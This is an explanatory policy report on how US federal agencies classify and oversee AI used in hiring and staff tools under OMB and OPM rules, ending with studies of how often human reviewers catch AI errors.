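# Human Oversight of Workforce-Facing AI Across US Federal Agencies

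## Workforce-facing AI in the federal government and what human oversight of it means

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways that affect their own staff. Employees use it for tasks such as asking a chatbot to translate a document, answer a question or draft a report. Agencies also use it to help make decisions about employees and job applicants, such as who gets hired, promoted or disciplined. "Workforce-facing AI" is a convenient name for both uses, but it has no statutory definition and is not a legal category. In both cases, agencies rely on people to check the software's output, and their staff has shrunk as their use of this software has grown.

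StateChat, the State Department's in-house chatbot, is an example of AI used as a staff tool. The department launched it in 2024 for jobs such as translation and answering questions, according to GovExec's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025). Diplomats also use it for research and for drafting cables, the formal reports that posts send home. Department staff produced about 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The federal fund, which put $18.2 million into the department's AI tools, reports that StateChat reaches 62,000 employees and saves users an average of two hours a week, by their own estimates. Two hours a week for 62,000 people comes to some six million hours a year, but the fund projects savings of nearly two million hours for 2026. Perhaps the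 average describes only regular users.

Résumé screening is the other kind of workforce-facing AI, whose output concerns a person who may never use the tool. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, described how it should work in a memorandum of August 27, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. The software finds the relevant parts of an application, summarizes them against the job's minimum qualifications and cites the documents it drew on. It may also recommend that an applicant does not qualify. An official then reads the underlying record and makes the determination.

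Whether a tool is workforce-facing depends on how it is used, and a single product can have both kinds of use. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, can draft cables, but in June 2025 Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reported that the department would also use it to pick the foreign service officers who sit on its selection boards, the panels that decide on promotions.

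Recent federal documents may refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, but an "SI module" in a training course covers the same chatbots as before. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

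### Where the person stands

Human oversight can mean at least three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With after-the-fact review, a person examines decisions that have already taken effect, because someone complains or because the agency checks a sample of past cases.

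A hypothetical applicant seeks an analyst's job that requires a year of specialized experience. The software that screens her résumé wrongly returns "does not meet minimum qualifications" because it failed to match the job title under which she gained that year of experience.

With a human in the loop, nothing happens to an application until a personnel specialist decides. The specialist opens the résumé, compares it with the requirement, finds the missing year of experience and records that the applicant qualifies. If the specialist is busy, the application waits. The danger is that the specialist will click "approve" without opening the résumé, in which case the applicant is rejected and the file still shows a human decision.

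With a human on the loop, the software drops the applicant from the list as soon as it produces its answer. The specialist sees a running queue of rejections, perhaps with an alert when the rejection rate jumps, and can restore the applicant before the list goes to the hiring manager. If the specialist is too busy to review the queue, the rejection stands.

Under after-the-fact review, the applicant receives her rejection letter before anyone checks the decision. She may ask for reconsideration if she suspects a mistake and knows how, or a quality reviewer may happen to check her file in a sample of closed cases. Either review can show that the software erred, but by then someone else may have the job. Sampling helps later applicants more than it helps her, because it gives the agency an idea of how often the software makes this mistake.

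OPM asks agencies to combine the three. Under its memorandum, an official decides each case on the underlying record. The memorandum also calls for sampling to establish that the software is accurate, with particular attention to outputs that would remove an applicant, and requires agencies to keep a route to reconsideration open.

A staff chatbot looks simpler to oversee, because the employee who typed the question is usually the first reviewer and often the only one, and a draft does nothing until somebody sends it. That changes once the software can act by itself. The State Department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, told GovExec in 2025 that the department was looking at "AI agents that will take actions for humans".

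Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called in-the-loop oversight "untenable" at a conference in October 2026. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He would rather have the tools do the work and then report back, which is oversight on the loop or after the fact, with minimal privileges for the tools and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. Rojas was giving the view of one program manager, and whether he is right depends partly on how much output there is to check.

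### How much AI agencies report

The closest available measure is the AI use case inventory, a public list that most agencies must update at least once a year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines these lists, which contain 3,611 uses for 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth over 2024 at nearly 70%, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) at 69%, and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* at 105%.

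Both figures are calculated correctly, but from different starting totals. GovExec measured from mid-December 2024, when OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. The lower figure, 69%, is measured from the 2,133 uses from 41 agencies that OMB listed by January 23, 2025. It is the better figure because the later count is more complete. GovExec also reports 56 agencies submitting in 2025, while Brookings reports 41, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

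Even 69% growth probably overstates the spread of AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because the agency changed what it reports, its spokeswoman told FedScoop. Without NASA in either year, growth is about 51%. Many reported uses are also not in regular service. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses for which agencies gave a stage were still in a pilot or earlier.

The inventory's total of 3,611 uses is not a measure of workforce-facing AI, because the uses range from summaries of clinical data at Veterans Affairs to the triage of threats at FBI field offices. Chatbot deployments are a better sign of what employees have access to. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in remarks reported by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large agencies (those under the Chief Financial Officers Act) had deployed at least one major chatbot to at least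 10,000 employees in 2025. Employees with access to a chatbot may not use it, but one such deployment can produce more text in a week than dozens of specialist tools, so the volume of output may be growing a good deal faster than the number of uses in the inventory.

OMB does not seem to have published a total for 2026 as of early December. The 2025 edition was late because the administration, citing a 43-day government shutdown, moved the agencies' deadline to January 28, 2026. The combined list followed in April.

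### Who writes the rules and who checks

OMB issues government-wide AI policy and chairs the council of Chief AI Officers, the officials who oversee AI use in each agency. OPM shapes policy on hiring, pay and performance management, and runs USAJOBS and USA Staffing, two of the main systems for federal hiring. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys and runs services that other agencies share. It also provides AI training with OMB and helps run the fund that paid for StateChat.

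The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and agency inspectors general are watchdogs separate from these. GAO audits agencies for Congress and has examined how selected agencies use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Inspectors general do similar work from inside a single agency. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board, a generative AI strategy and better labeling of its riskier AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

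The inventory requirement is the oldest of the rules now in force. President Trump created it in 2020, near the end of his first term, through Executive Order 13960, which also set out principles for trustworthy AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance to agencies on their use of AI. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into statute through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023.

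None of this set out safeguards for particular uses in much detail. OMB issued its first government-wide AI policy in March 2024, under President Biden, MeriTalk reported. That memorandum, M-24-10, required minimum safeguards for uses that agencies labeled "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI when he returned to office, and on April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21.

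The new memorandum, M-25-21, places far more emphasis on speed than the old one but keeps many of its requirements. Agencies kept their Chief AI Officers and AI inventories, as Brookings points out, and they must still apply minimum safeguards to risky uses. OMB merged the two risk labels into one, "high-impact", for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to things such as employment. Agencies had a year to implement and document the safeguards or stop using the AI. In August 2026, OPM was still treating M-25-21 as the controlling text.

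### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, M-25-21 requires an agency to:

1. Test the AI before deployment. An agency without access to the code or model can query the service and observe its answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data, likely effects and cost. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.
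3. Monitor the AI once it is running, with testing and periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it, on the specific system they use.
5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Offer end users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate, and use what they send.

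The memorandum requires oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and leaves each agency to decide what is suitable. It does not use the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop". OMB's only example, in a footnote, is an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where requiring prior approval would be a mistake. Periodic review and appeals both take place after the fact. An agency therefore appears able to meet all seven requirements without having a person approve each output, so what Rojas wants does not seem to be a breach in itself.

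Human review may matter more for AI uses that are not classified as high-impact. OPM holds that résumé screening is generally not high-impact when an official independently reviews the record and decides on that basis. If the official only approves the software's output, that reasoning no longer holds and the seven practices apply.

Only 445 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory were labeled high-impact. The label mostly won't apply to chatbots that draft and summarize, although OMB presumes some translation to be high-impact, for instance when it directly informs an agency decision. For generative AI in general, OMB asks each agency to write an acceptable-use policy with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms" and leaves the content to the agency.

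M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system; other policies govern that AI. Intelligence agencies must follow parts of the memorandum but not the sections on identifying high-impact uses and applying the minimum practices, which OMB only encourages them to adopt. The Defense Department has a narrower exemption. It does not have to list its individual uses in the inventory, but it must apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI outside its national security systems and intelligence elements.

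OMB's definition of AI also leaves a gap in hiring, because it excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". M-25-21 therefore does not cover a program that rejects every résumé lacking a certain keyword, even if the program turns away many applicants.

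## How agencies decide which AI uses need stronger safeguards

The seven minimum practices apply only to high-impact AI, so an agency must first decide whether its use of AI is high-impact. Because this classification depends on the use rather than the product, two offices can run the same software and correctly classify their uses differently.

### From definition to determination

OMB defines high-impact AI in two halves, and a use must satisfy both. The AI's output has to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. That decision or action must then have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

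- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

Most decisions about staff meet the second half of the definition, since rejecting an applicant affects her access to employment. Whether a use is high-impact therefore usually depends on the first half, the principal-basis test. OMB wrote "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision may have more than one. An AI score could therefore count even if an interview carried as much weight. OMB does not say how much weight is enough. It does say that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a person in the process does not by itself determine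 whether the use is high-impact.

OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. One is "[d]etermination of the terms or conditions of Federal employment", which covers pre-employment screening, reasonable accommodation, pay, promotion, performance management, hiring, termination, recommendations for discipline and reassignment. The safeguards apply to a tool in one of these categories unless the agency makes the case that they should not.

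The list is awkwardly worded. OMB presumes high impact for AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the categories. Read literally, this means an agency must decide whether the AI is a principal basis before the presumption applies, which leaves little to presume except the size of the effect. OPM's reading is more workable. It first asks whether the use falls in a category, then whether the output is a principal basis. An agency that preferred the literal reading could conclude that the presumption never applied and keep no record of why.

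The Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, had a wider presumption, which covered employment tools that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, as the law firm Seyfarth pointed out. A résumé summary that nudges a specialist toward rejection fits that description better than it fits "principal basis". But according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), the older definition of rights-impacting AI also depended on that test. An agency could therefore already avoid the label by arguing that the output was not a principal basis for a decision. The 2025 change mainly affected how many uses an agency had to argue about.

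An official who concludes that a presumed use does not meet the definition must notify the Chief AI Officer of this determination in writing. The Chief AI Officer tracks determinations, gives them to OMB on request and may overturn them at any time, but does not have to approve them first. A waiver, which exempts a high-impact use from one or more of the practices, requires a decision by the Chief AI Officer, yearly recertification and a report to OMB within 30 days. Removing a use from all seven practices through a determination therefore takes less procedure than waiving one of them. There is some logic to this, because a determination is in effect a finding that the practices never applied, but it still gives an official who is unsure a reason to prefer a determination.

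Publishing the determinations might make up for the lighter procedure. OMB requires each agency to release a summary of every determination with its justification, and promised detailed instructions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets a date and a method for publishing waivers but not for publishing determinations. Its inventory fields include a multiple-choice entry for whether a use is high-impact, but no field for the reasons. Some agencies have still explained their reasons in a sentence or two.

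OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out "when possible", and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. It is also unclear how the opt-out applies to hiring, because an applicant whose résumé passes through a screening tool may never interact with the tool in the ordinary sense.

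### OPM's test for hiring tools

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sent the memorandum of August 27, 2026 to agency heads to show how these rules apply to hiring. The memorandum is advice, and each agency remains responsible for its determinations. OPM consulted OMB on its views but describes them as its own.

The memorandum centers on a table that applies three steps to seven kinds of hiring task. The agency first asks whether the use falls in a presumed category or otherwise meets the definition. It then asks whether the AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Finally, it checks what other conditions apply, such as personnel law.

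For the middle step, OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that the agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision. A use may still be high-impact when a person approves every result, if the approval rests on the AI's output. If the applicant's record independently justifies the decision, an output that merely informed it is not a principal basis. In OPM's view, an official who independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result has usually supplied that separate justification.

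| What the AI does | When OPM generally considers it not high-impact | When OPM would treat it differently |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts position descriptions and job announcements | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Drafts qualification requirements, rating plans and interview questions | Staff validate the material against the job's actual duties | The agency does not perform and document that validation before use |
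| Screens résumés and eligibility documents | An official reviews the whole application and decides on that basis | Officials ratify the output without independent review |
| Recommends rejections or explains why candidates match | The official's reasons trace to evidence in the application | The recorded reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scores or ranks candidates | An official can trace each score to the adopted rating plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace the score, or the AI scores alone with no reviewable basis |
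| Checks a file before the final job offer | The AI only flags administrative problems for staff to verify | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
| Analyzes completed hiring in aggregate | No decision about an individual follows | Someone reuses the results for a decision about an individual, which needs a new assessment |

A mistake in the drafting rows may affect more people than one in the other rows, even though drafting looks less risky. If AI drafts a qualification requirement for experience that the job does not need, every applicant without that experience fails, and each rejection looks correct when a reviewer checks it against the requirement. To prevent this, OPM relies on validation by people who know the job. Agencies already use AI for closely related work. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) reports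 that a General Services Administration official said AI helps managers develop job classifications quickly.

For the scoring row, the official must be able to confirm that the adopted plan produces the score given. A language model's plausible explanation of why a candidate deserves 82 points would not be enough unless the official could trace it to particular elements of the plan.

### One résumé, two officials

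Consider again the hypothetical applicant whose year of specialized experience the software misses. It summarizes her résumé and recommends that she does not qualify.

In one version, the official reads the whole application, including the AI's summary, compares it with the requirement and finds the missing year. She records that the applicant qualifies and cites the lines of the résumé that show it. The use is presumed high-impact because it is pre-employment screening. Under the second step, however, the output is not a principal basis for the decision, because the résumé and the official's judgment supply the justification. The result would be the same if the software had been right and the official had rejected the applicant after checking. Under the third step, OPM also requires that the output identify the documents it relies on, that the official have access to them, and that the agency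 establish accuracy through sampling and quality assurance. An official then documents the determination to the Chief AI Officer, and the seven practices do not apply.

In the other version, the same presumption applies, but the official reads in the AI's summary that the applicant has no qualifying experience, copies the explanation into the file and clicks "approve". The applicant is then rejected unless someone reviews the decision. Because the AI's output supplies the justification, OPM says the use "must be treated as high-impact". The agency has to apply the minimum practices, obtain a waiver for those it cannot apply, or stop using the tool.

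The two versions involve the same software, résumé and approval screen. The classification depends on what the official did for a few minutes, which may not be recorded in the file. OPM would catch an official who pasted in the AI's explanation, but it would have a much harder time catching one who wrote "no specialized experience at the required level" in her own words without opening the résumé.

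Agencies also classify a whole use at once, although officials review one case at a time. In an office of ten specialists, eight might read every file while two ratify summaries when they are busy. OPM refers to offices where officials "in practice" ratify outputs, but does not say what share of cases would make the whole use high-impact. Elsewhere it tells agencies to look at the "documented workflow", which could lead to a different classification. An agency filling in a form will probably describe its written procedure.

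Under one OPM condition that could settle the matter, the official should be someone who would reach the same result from the source documents alone. An agency could test this by having a second official decide a sample of cases without the AI's summary and comparing the decisions, but OPM does not ask agencies to do so.

### Who checks the reviewers

A determination that résumé screening is not high-impact rests on the factual claim that officials read the record and make up their own minds. Once an agency makes that claim, it no longer has to follow the practices that would help check it, including testing, periodic human review, operator training and independent reading of the impact assessment. If the claim is false, the use is high-impact, but the agency may never collect the evidence that would show it. Experiments in other settings have found that people often miss a machine's mistakes,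 which gives some reason to want that evidence.

OPM anticipated part of this objection. It says human sign-off alone does not exempt a use, the documented record must show independent judgment, and agencies must sample for accuracy. Other personnel law still applies however a use is labeled. Agencies must validate their assessments against the job, apply veterans' preference correctly, accommodate disabilities, protect applicants' data, keep each hiring action auditable, and preserve ways to seek reconsideration. OPM wants agencies to verify most of this before deployment and periodically afterwards.

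This is much more than a signature, but it covers the software better than it covers the reviewer. Suppose an agency checks a sample of the tool's outputs and finds that 97% are right. Among 10,000 applications, about 300 outputs would be wrong. If officials catch nine in ten of those errors, about 30 applicants end up with a wrong result. If they catch two in ten, about 240 do. The sample of outputs would look the same in both cases. Knowing the sample's result may even make reviewers catch fewer errors, because a specialist who knows that the tool is right 97% of the time has less reason to open the résumé.

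An agency could instead have a second official reread the files for a sample of final decisions, and would then learn about its reviewers too. OPM's wording permits this but does not require it. The audit trail is similarly limited because it preserves what the official wrote, which helps a later inspector but does not establish that the official read anything. OPM notes in a footnote that its language on reconsideration restates existing avenues and creates no new right.

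OPM's model text for determinations comes closest to providing a test of the review itself. An agency that adopts it promises to revisit the finding if tests or audits show that the review controls "are not functioning as documented". The text is an optional convenience, and the promise means little unless someone runs the tests. OPM also says that it does not intend the memorandum to be more restrictive than M-25-21, so the sampling requirement is better understood as a condition for relying on OPM's view than as a separate duty.

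Some outside checking may follow, since OPM plans to cover AI-assisted steps when it oversees the applicant examining it delegates to agencies. For now, its reply addresses the agency that treats a click as an exemption, but not the probably more common case in which specialists start out reading every file and read less as the backlog grows. An agency can close that gap itself by making each determination depend on regular rereading of reviewed cases, and neither memorandum prevents this.

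### How agencies have applied the label

According to Brookings, agencies flagged 351 uses in 2024, or 16.5% of the inventory, under the older rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories. The 2025 inventory had 445 high-impact uses, about a quarter more, but they made up a smaller share, 12.3%.

Part of the fall in the high-impact share came from a change in NASA's reporting rather than from the definition. The change increased the total number of reported uses, but NASA has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. Agencies also applied the high-impact label to most of the uses that had carried its predecessor. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses flagged in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, while eight others gained the label. For more than half of the 32, the agency's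 reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

The same figures imply that roughly 10% of entries without a match in 2024 carried the label, compared with as many as 18% of the matched uses. Some of the unmatched entries are old uses with new names, and many are research projects or early trials, so the gap is weak evidence that agencies have become more lenient. It does suggest that the share fell more because of what agencies added than because of what they relabeled.

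Agencies determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, FedScoop reported, or about one for every four that kept the label. The Department of Homeland Security made this determination often, for 46 of its 205 active uses in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It justified most of the 46 by saying that the technology only supported a decision.

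Offices do not apply the definition of high-impact AI consistently in their inventories, and consistency is a better test of the definition than the total number of uses given that label. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed uses from the high-impact category when the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept the label on uses whose output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labeled it high-impact.

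Differences between departments are harder to interpret. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's file, lists 445 high-impact uses, 384 of them at the Departments of Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.' It stands out* reports that the label covers 59% of the Veterans Affairs inventory but only two of nearly 450 uses at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Different missions must explain some of this gap, but they do not obviously explain why HHS did not list a planned tool for the initial scoring of scholarship applicants' essays even as presumed high-impact. OPM's table would presume a tool that scored job applicants' essays to be high-impact.

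In January 2026, ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates, and it labeled the tool high-impact. FedScoop found that ICE was still working on the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review at the time. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE had retired the tool by July, but gives no official reason. The label fit the definition of high-impact if the scores drove selection, but ICE still started using the tool before the safeguards were ready.

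### Relabeling around the April deadline

Agencies had one year, ending April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices in place. Around that date, some agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did so for two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for an AI-powered records management system. EPA's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) page lists the revised file with a date of April 7, four days after the deadline.

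The Energy Department may well have been correcting a mistake. Copilot is a general office assistant, and OMB's reporting instructions treat drafting and summarizing as routine uses that agencies can report collectively, provided they are not high-impact. It is difficult to see why Copilot had the high-impact label unless the laboratory used it for something more serious than office work. The department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment. EPA described its own work as routine verification of risk levels. The timing is consistent with either a correction or an effort to avoid the safeguards, because a deadline prompts agencies to review their labels and is also when the high-impact label starts to bring extra requirements.

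Homeland Security's revisions in July show why it would help to publish reasons for classifications. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) moved a mobile identity tool for travelers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no justification and erased the safeguard information it had entered, FedScoop reported. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," said Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. OMB requires the safeguard fields only for deployed high-impact uses, so the reporting rules may have allowed the deletion. The department did justify downgrading a visa database, and it raised one airport screening tool to high-impact.

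ICE also moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE removed the safeguard fields for this tool too. They had all read "in-progress". A limit on how long a pilot may last would make such changes easier to judge.

### How narrow the category should be

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the principal-basis test sets the wrong threshold. She told FedScoop that AI in government usually informs a person, and that whether it is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". The phrase may confuse some officials, and others may use it as a loophole. She thinks it is much easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the definition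 "extremely narrow".

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, has questioned whether agencies are reading the definition faithfully or opportunistically, given justifications only two sentences long. But he told FedScoop that the OPM memorandum was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). He worries most that AI can assess applicants, summarize them and recommend what to do about them, and so clearly affect who gets hired, without being subject to the safeguards.

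OPM sees the opposite problem. Its chief information officer, Starr, argues in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. He attributes this to incentives, since a human resources employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while others benefit from faster hiring. Meanwhile, applicants wait or take other jobs. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

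Starr does not say how many agencies made this mistake. Brookings' interviews with current and former federal technologists, who described a culture wary of risk, offer some support for his view, as perhaps do the Copilot entries at Oak Ridge. The health department's inventory suggests the opposite mistake. Both mistakes are probably common, since offices have been applying the test so differently, and clearer guidance from OPM could reduce both.

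Friedler's line would be easier to apply, but it would cover a great many uses, because AI would be part of the process whenever a manager asked a chatbot to summarize a file before making a decision. Agencies have not finished documenting safeguards for many of the uses they already label high-impact, and requiring the full set for hundreds more might produce little more than paperwork. Her test seems better suited to triggering one lighter requirement, such as reviewing a sample of decisions people made with the AI's help. That would address the weakest point in OPM's position without restoring all seven practices.

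It is unclear how much time the narrow reading saves. Starr does not break down the 87 days, so the share spent reading résumés is unknown. A screening tool stays outside the high-impact category only if the official still considers the whole application. The software can speed up that review by pointing to the relevant lines, but most of the remaining time could be saved only if the official skipped the rest, which would make the use high-impact under OPM's own test.

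## What human reviewers catch and miss

OPM treats most résumé screening as not high-impact because an official reads the record and decides independently. Researchers have tested how well crowdworkers, caseworkers, teachers and child protection staff do this kind of checking. There seems to be no published figure for how often federal officials catch mistakes made by the AI they review, so most of the evidence comes from outside the federal government.

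The most useful measure is the catch rate, the percentage of wrong outputs under review that the reviewer corrects. Measuring it requires someone who knows the right answers. The override rate, the percentage of all reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is easier to pull from a log but hard to interpret. If a tool is wrong in 3 cases out of 100 and the reviewer overrides 3, she may have caught every error or overridden three correct outputs.

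### The steps of a review

Suppose an official is checking the AI summary that wrongly says the hypothetical applicant lacks a year of specialized experience. To catch the error, she has to get through five steps:

1. **Notice** that the summary might be wrong, which takes time and attention.
2. **Understand** what the job requires and that work under a different title can count, which takes competence.
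3. **Compare** the summary with the résumé, which takes access to the evidence and more time.
4. **Decide** that the software is wrong and she is right, which takes a motive to disagree with it.
5. **Act** before the rejection goes out, which takes authority and a way to change the result.

An official misses an error if she fails at any of the five steps in reviewing it. If the steps are independent and she succeeds at each one nine times in ten, she would catch only about 59% of errors.

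*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and lists five preconditions for it to work. For monitoring, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the overseer has to be able to act, which includes having permission, skill and willingness, and a workable intervention has to exist at that moment.

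The framework draws on earlier research, and nobody has yet shown that agencies meeting all five preconditions catch more errors. It is still useful for finding gaps. When Gaube and colleagues applied it to a hiring case with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. They also warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's output. Such targets give officials a reason not to use their authority to disagree with it.

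### Errors on the screen and errors in the rules

People catch far more errors when the right answer is in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people through an online work platform and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure labeled as the AI's answer, and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the answers themselves, modeling the errors on mistakes language models had made with similar tables. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong answer.

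Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the AI took a number from the wrong year or emissions category in the table. They caught 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. For one table, the AI's figure was correct, but participants needed to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why. Only 21% judged that figure correctly, so not knowing how emissions are counted led people to reject a correct answer as well as miss errors.

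A résumé summary can contain both kinds of error. Anyone can check a job's end date against the résumé, but a reviewer needs to know the hiring rules to notice that the software failed to recognize a job as qualifying experience. Personnel specialists know those rules much better than crowdworkers know emissions accounting, so the 31% figure doesn't predict how well specialists would do, but the gap between the two kinds of error probably applies to them too.

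Professional experience did not protect caseworkers from a chatbot's errors in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food assistance under SNAP (formerly food stamps). They had about four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each. The researchers scripted the suggestions and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%.

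The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Chatbot suggestions raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The gain was 8 points with the worst chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, and 27 points with the best, which were right at least 96% of the time.

The results for individual questions are less reassuring. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, unaided caseworkers answered 38% correctly. Correct suggestions raised that figure to 73%, and wrong ones lowered it by 18 points, to about 20%. Caseworkers therefore caught about one in five wrong suggestions, but would have answered nearly twice as many of these questions correctly without the chatbot. On the easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two thirds. There were only four easy questions, but unaided caseworkers usually got them right, so people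 were giving up answers they knew.

A correct suggestion raises accuracy by 35 points and a wrong one lowers it by 18, so on those 35 questions a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about a third of the time. A tool can therefore improve the average even if its reviewers miss most of its mistakes. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would see the improvement but not how many mistakes its reviewers missed.

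Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers in the experiment not to use outside tools such as Google, which left them little chance to compare the suggestions with a source. An official who consults the policy manual should do better. The caseworkers spent about as long on each question with a suggestion (a median of 37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds), so they do not seem to have used the help to free up time for checking.

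### Harsh scores from a machine

Reviewers may leave even an obvious error uncorrected if it appears to come from a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work scored 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair score by counting. The fair score was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own score.

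On average, the teachers' own scores were about 1.4 points from the fair score when the harsh score came from a colleague and about 1.6 points from it when the harsh score came from the AI. The plain averages differ by about 14%, but Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the distance from the fair score by 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers and counties. For the lenient score, the label made no statistically significant difference.

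Seeing a score affected teachers more than how it was labeled. The original error was three points, and nearly half of it remained after teachers' corrections, even when they thought a colleague had made it. They did worse with the lenient score, ending up 1.8 to 1.9 points off under either label. Some may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. Even so, a second person who sees the first result before forming a view is a weak check, whether a human or a machine produced that result.

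In hiring, the harsh error is a wrongful rejection. If officials behave like these teachers, they would let more wrongful rejections stand when the recommendation comes from software. The teachers who deferred most to the AI's harsh score tended to be younger, more educated and more confident with technology, although the estimates for some of these groups overlap. An agency that asks for volunteers to review AI output would probably get people with these traits.

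### Bias that a single file does not show

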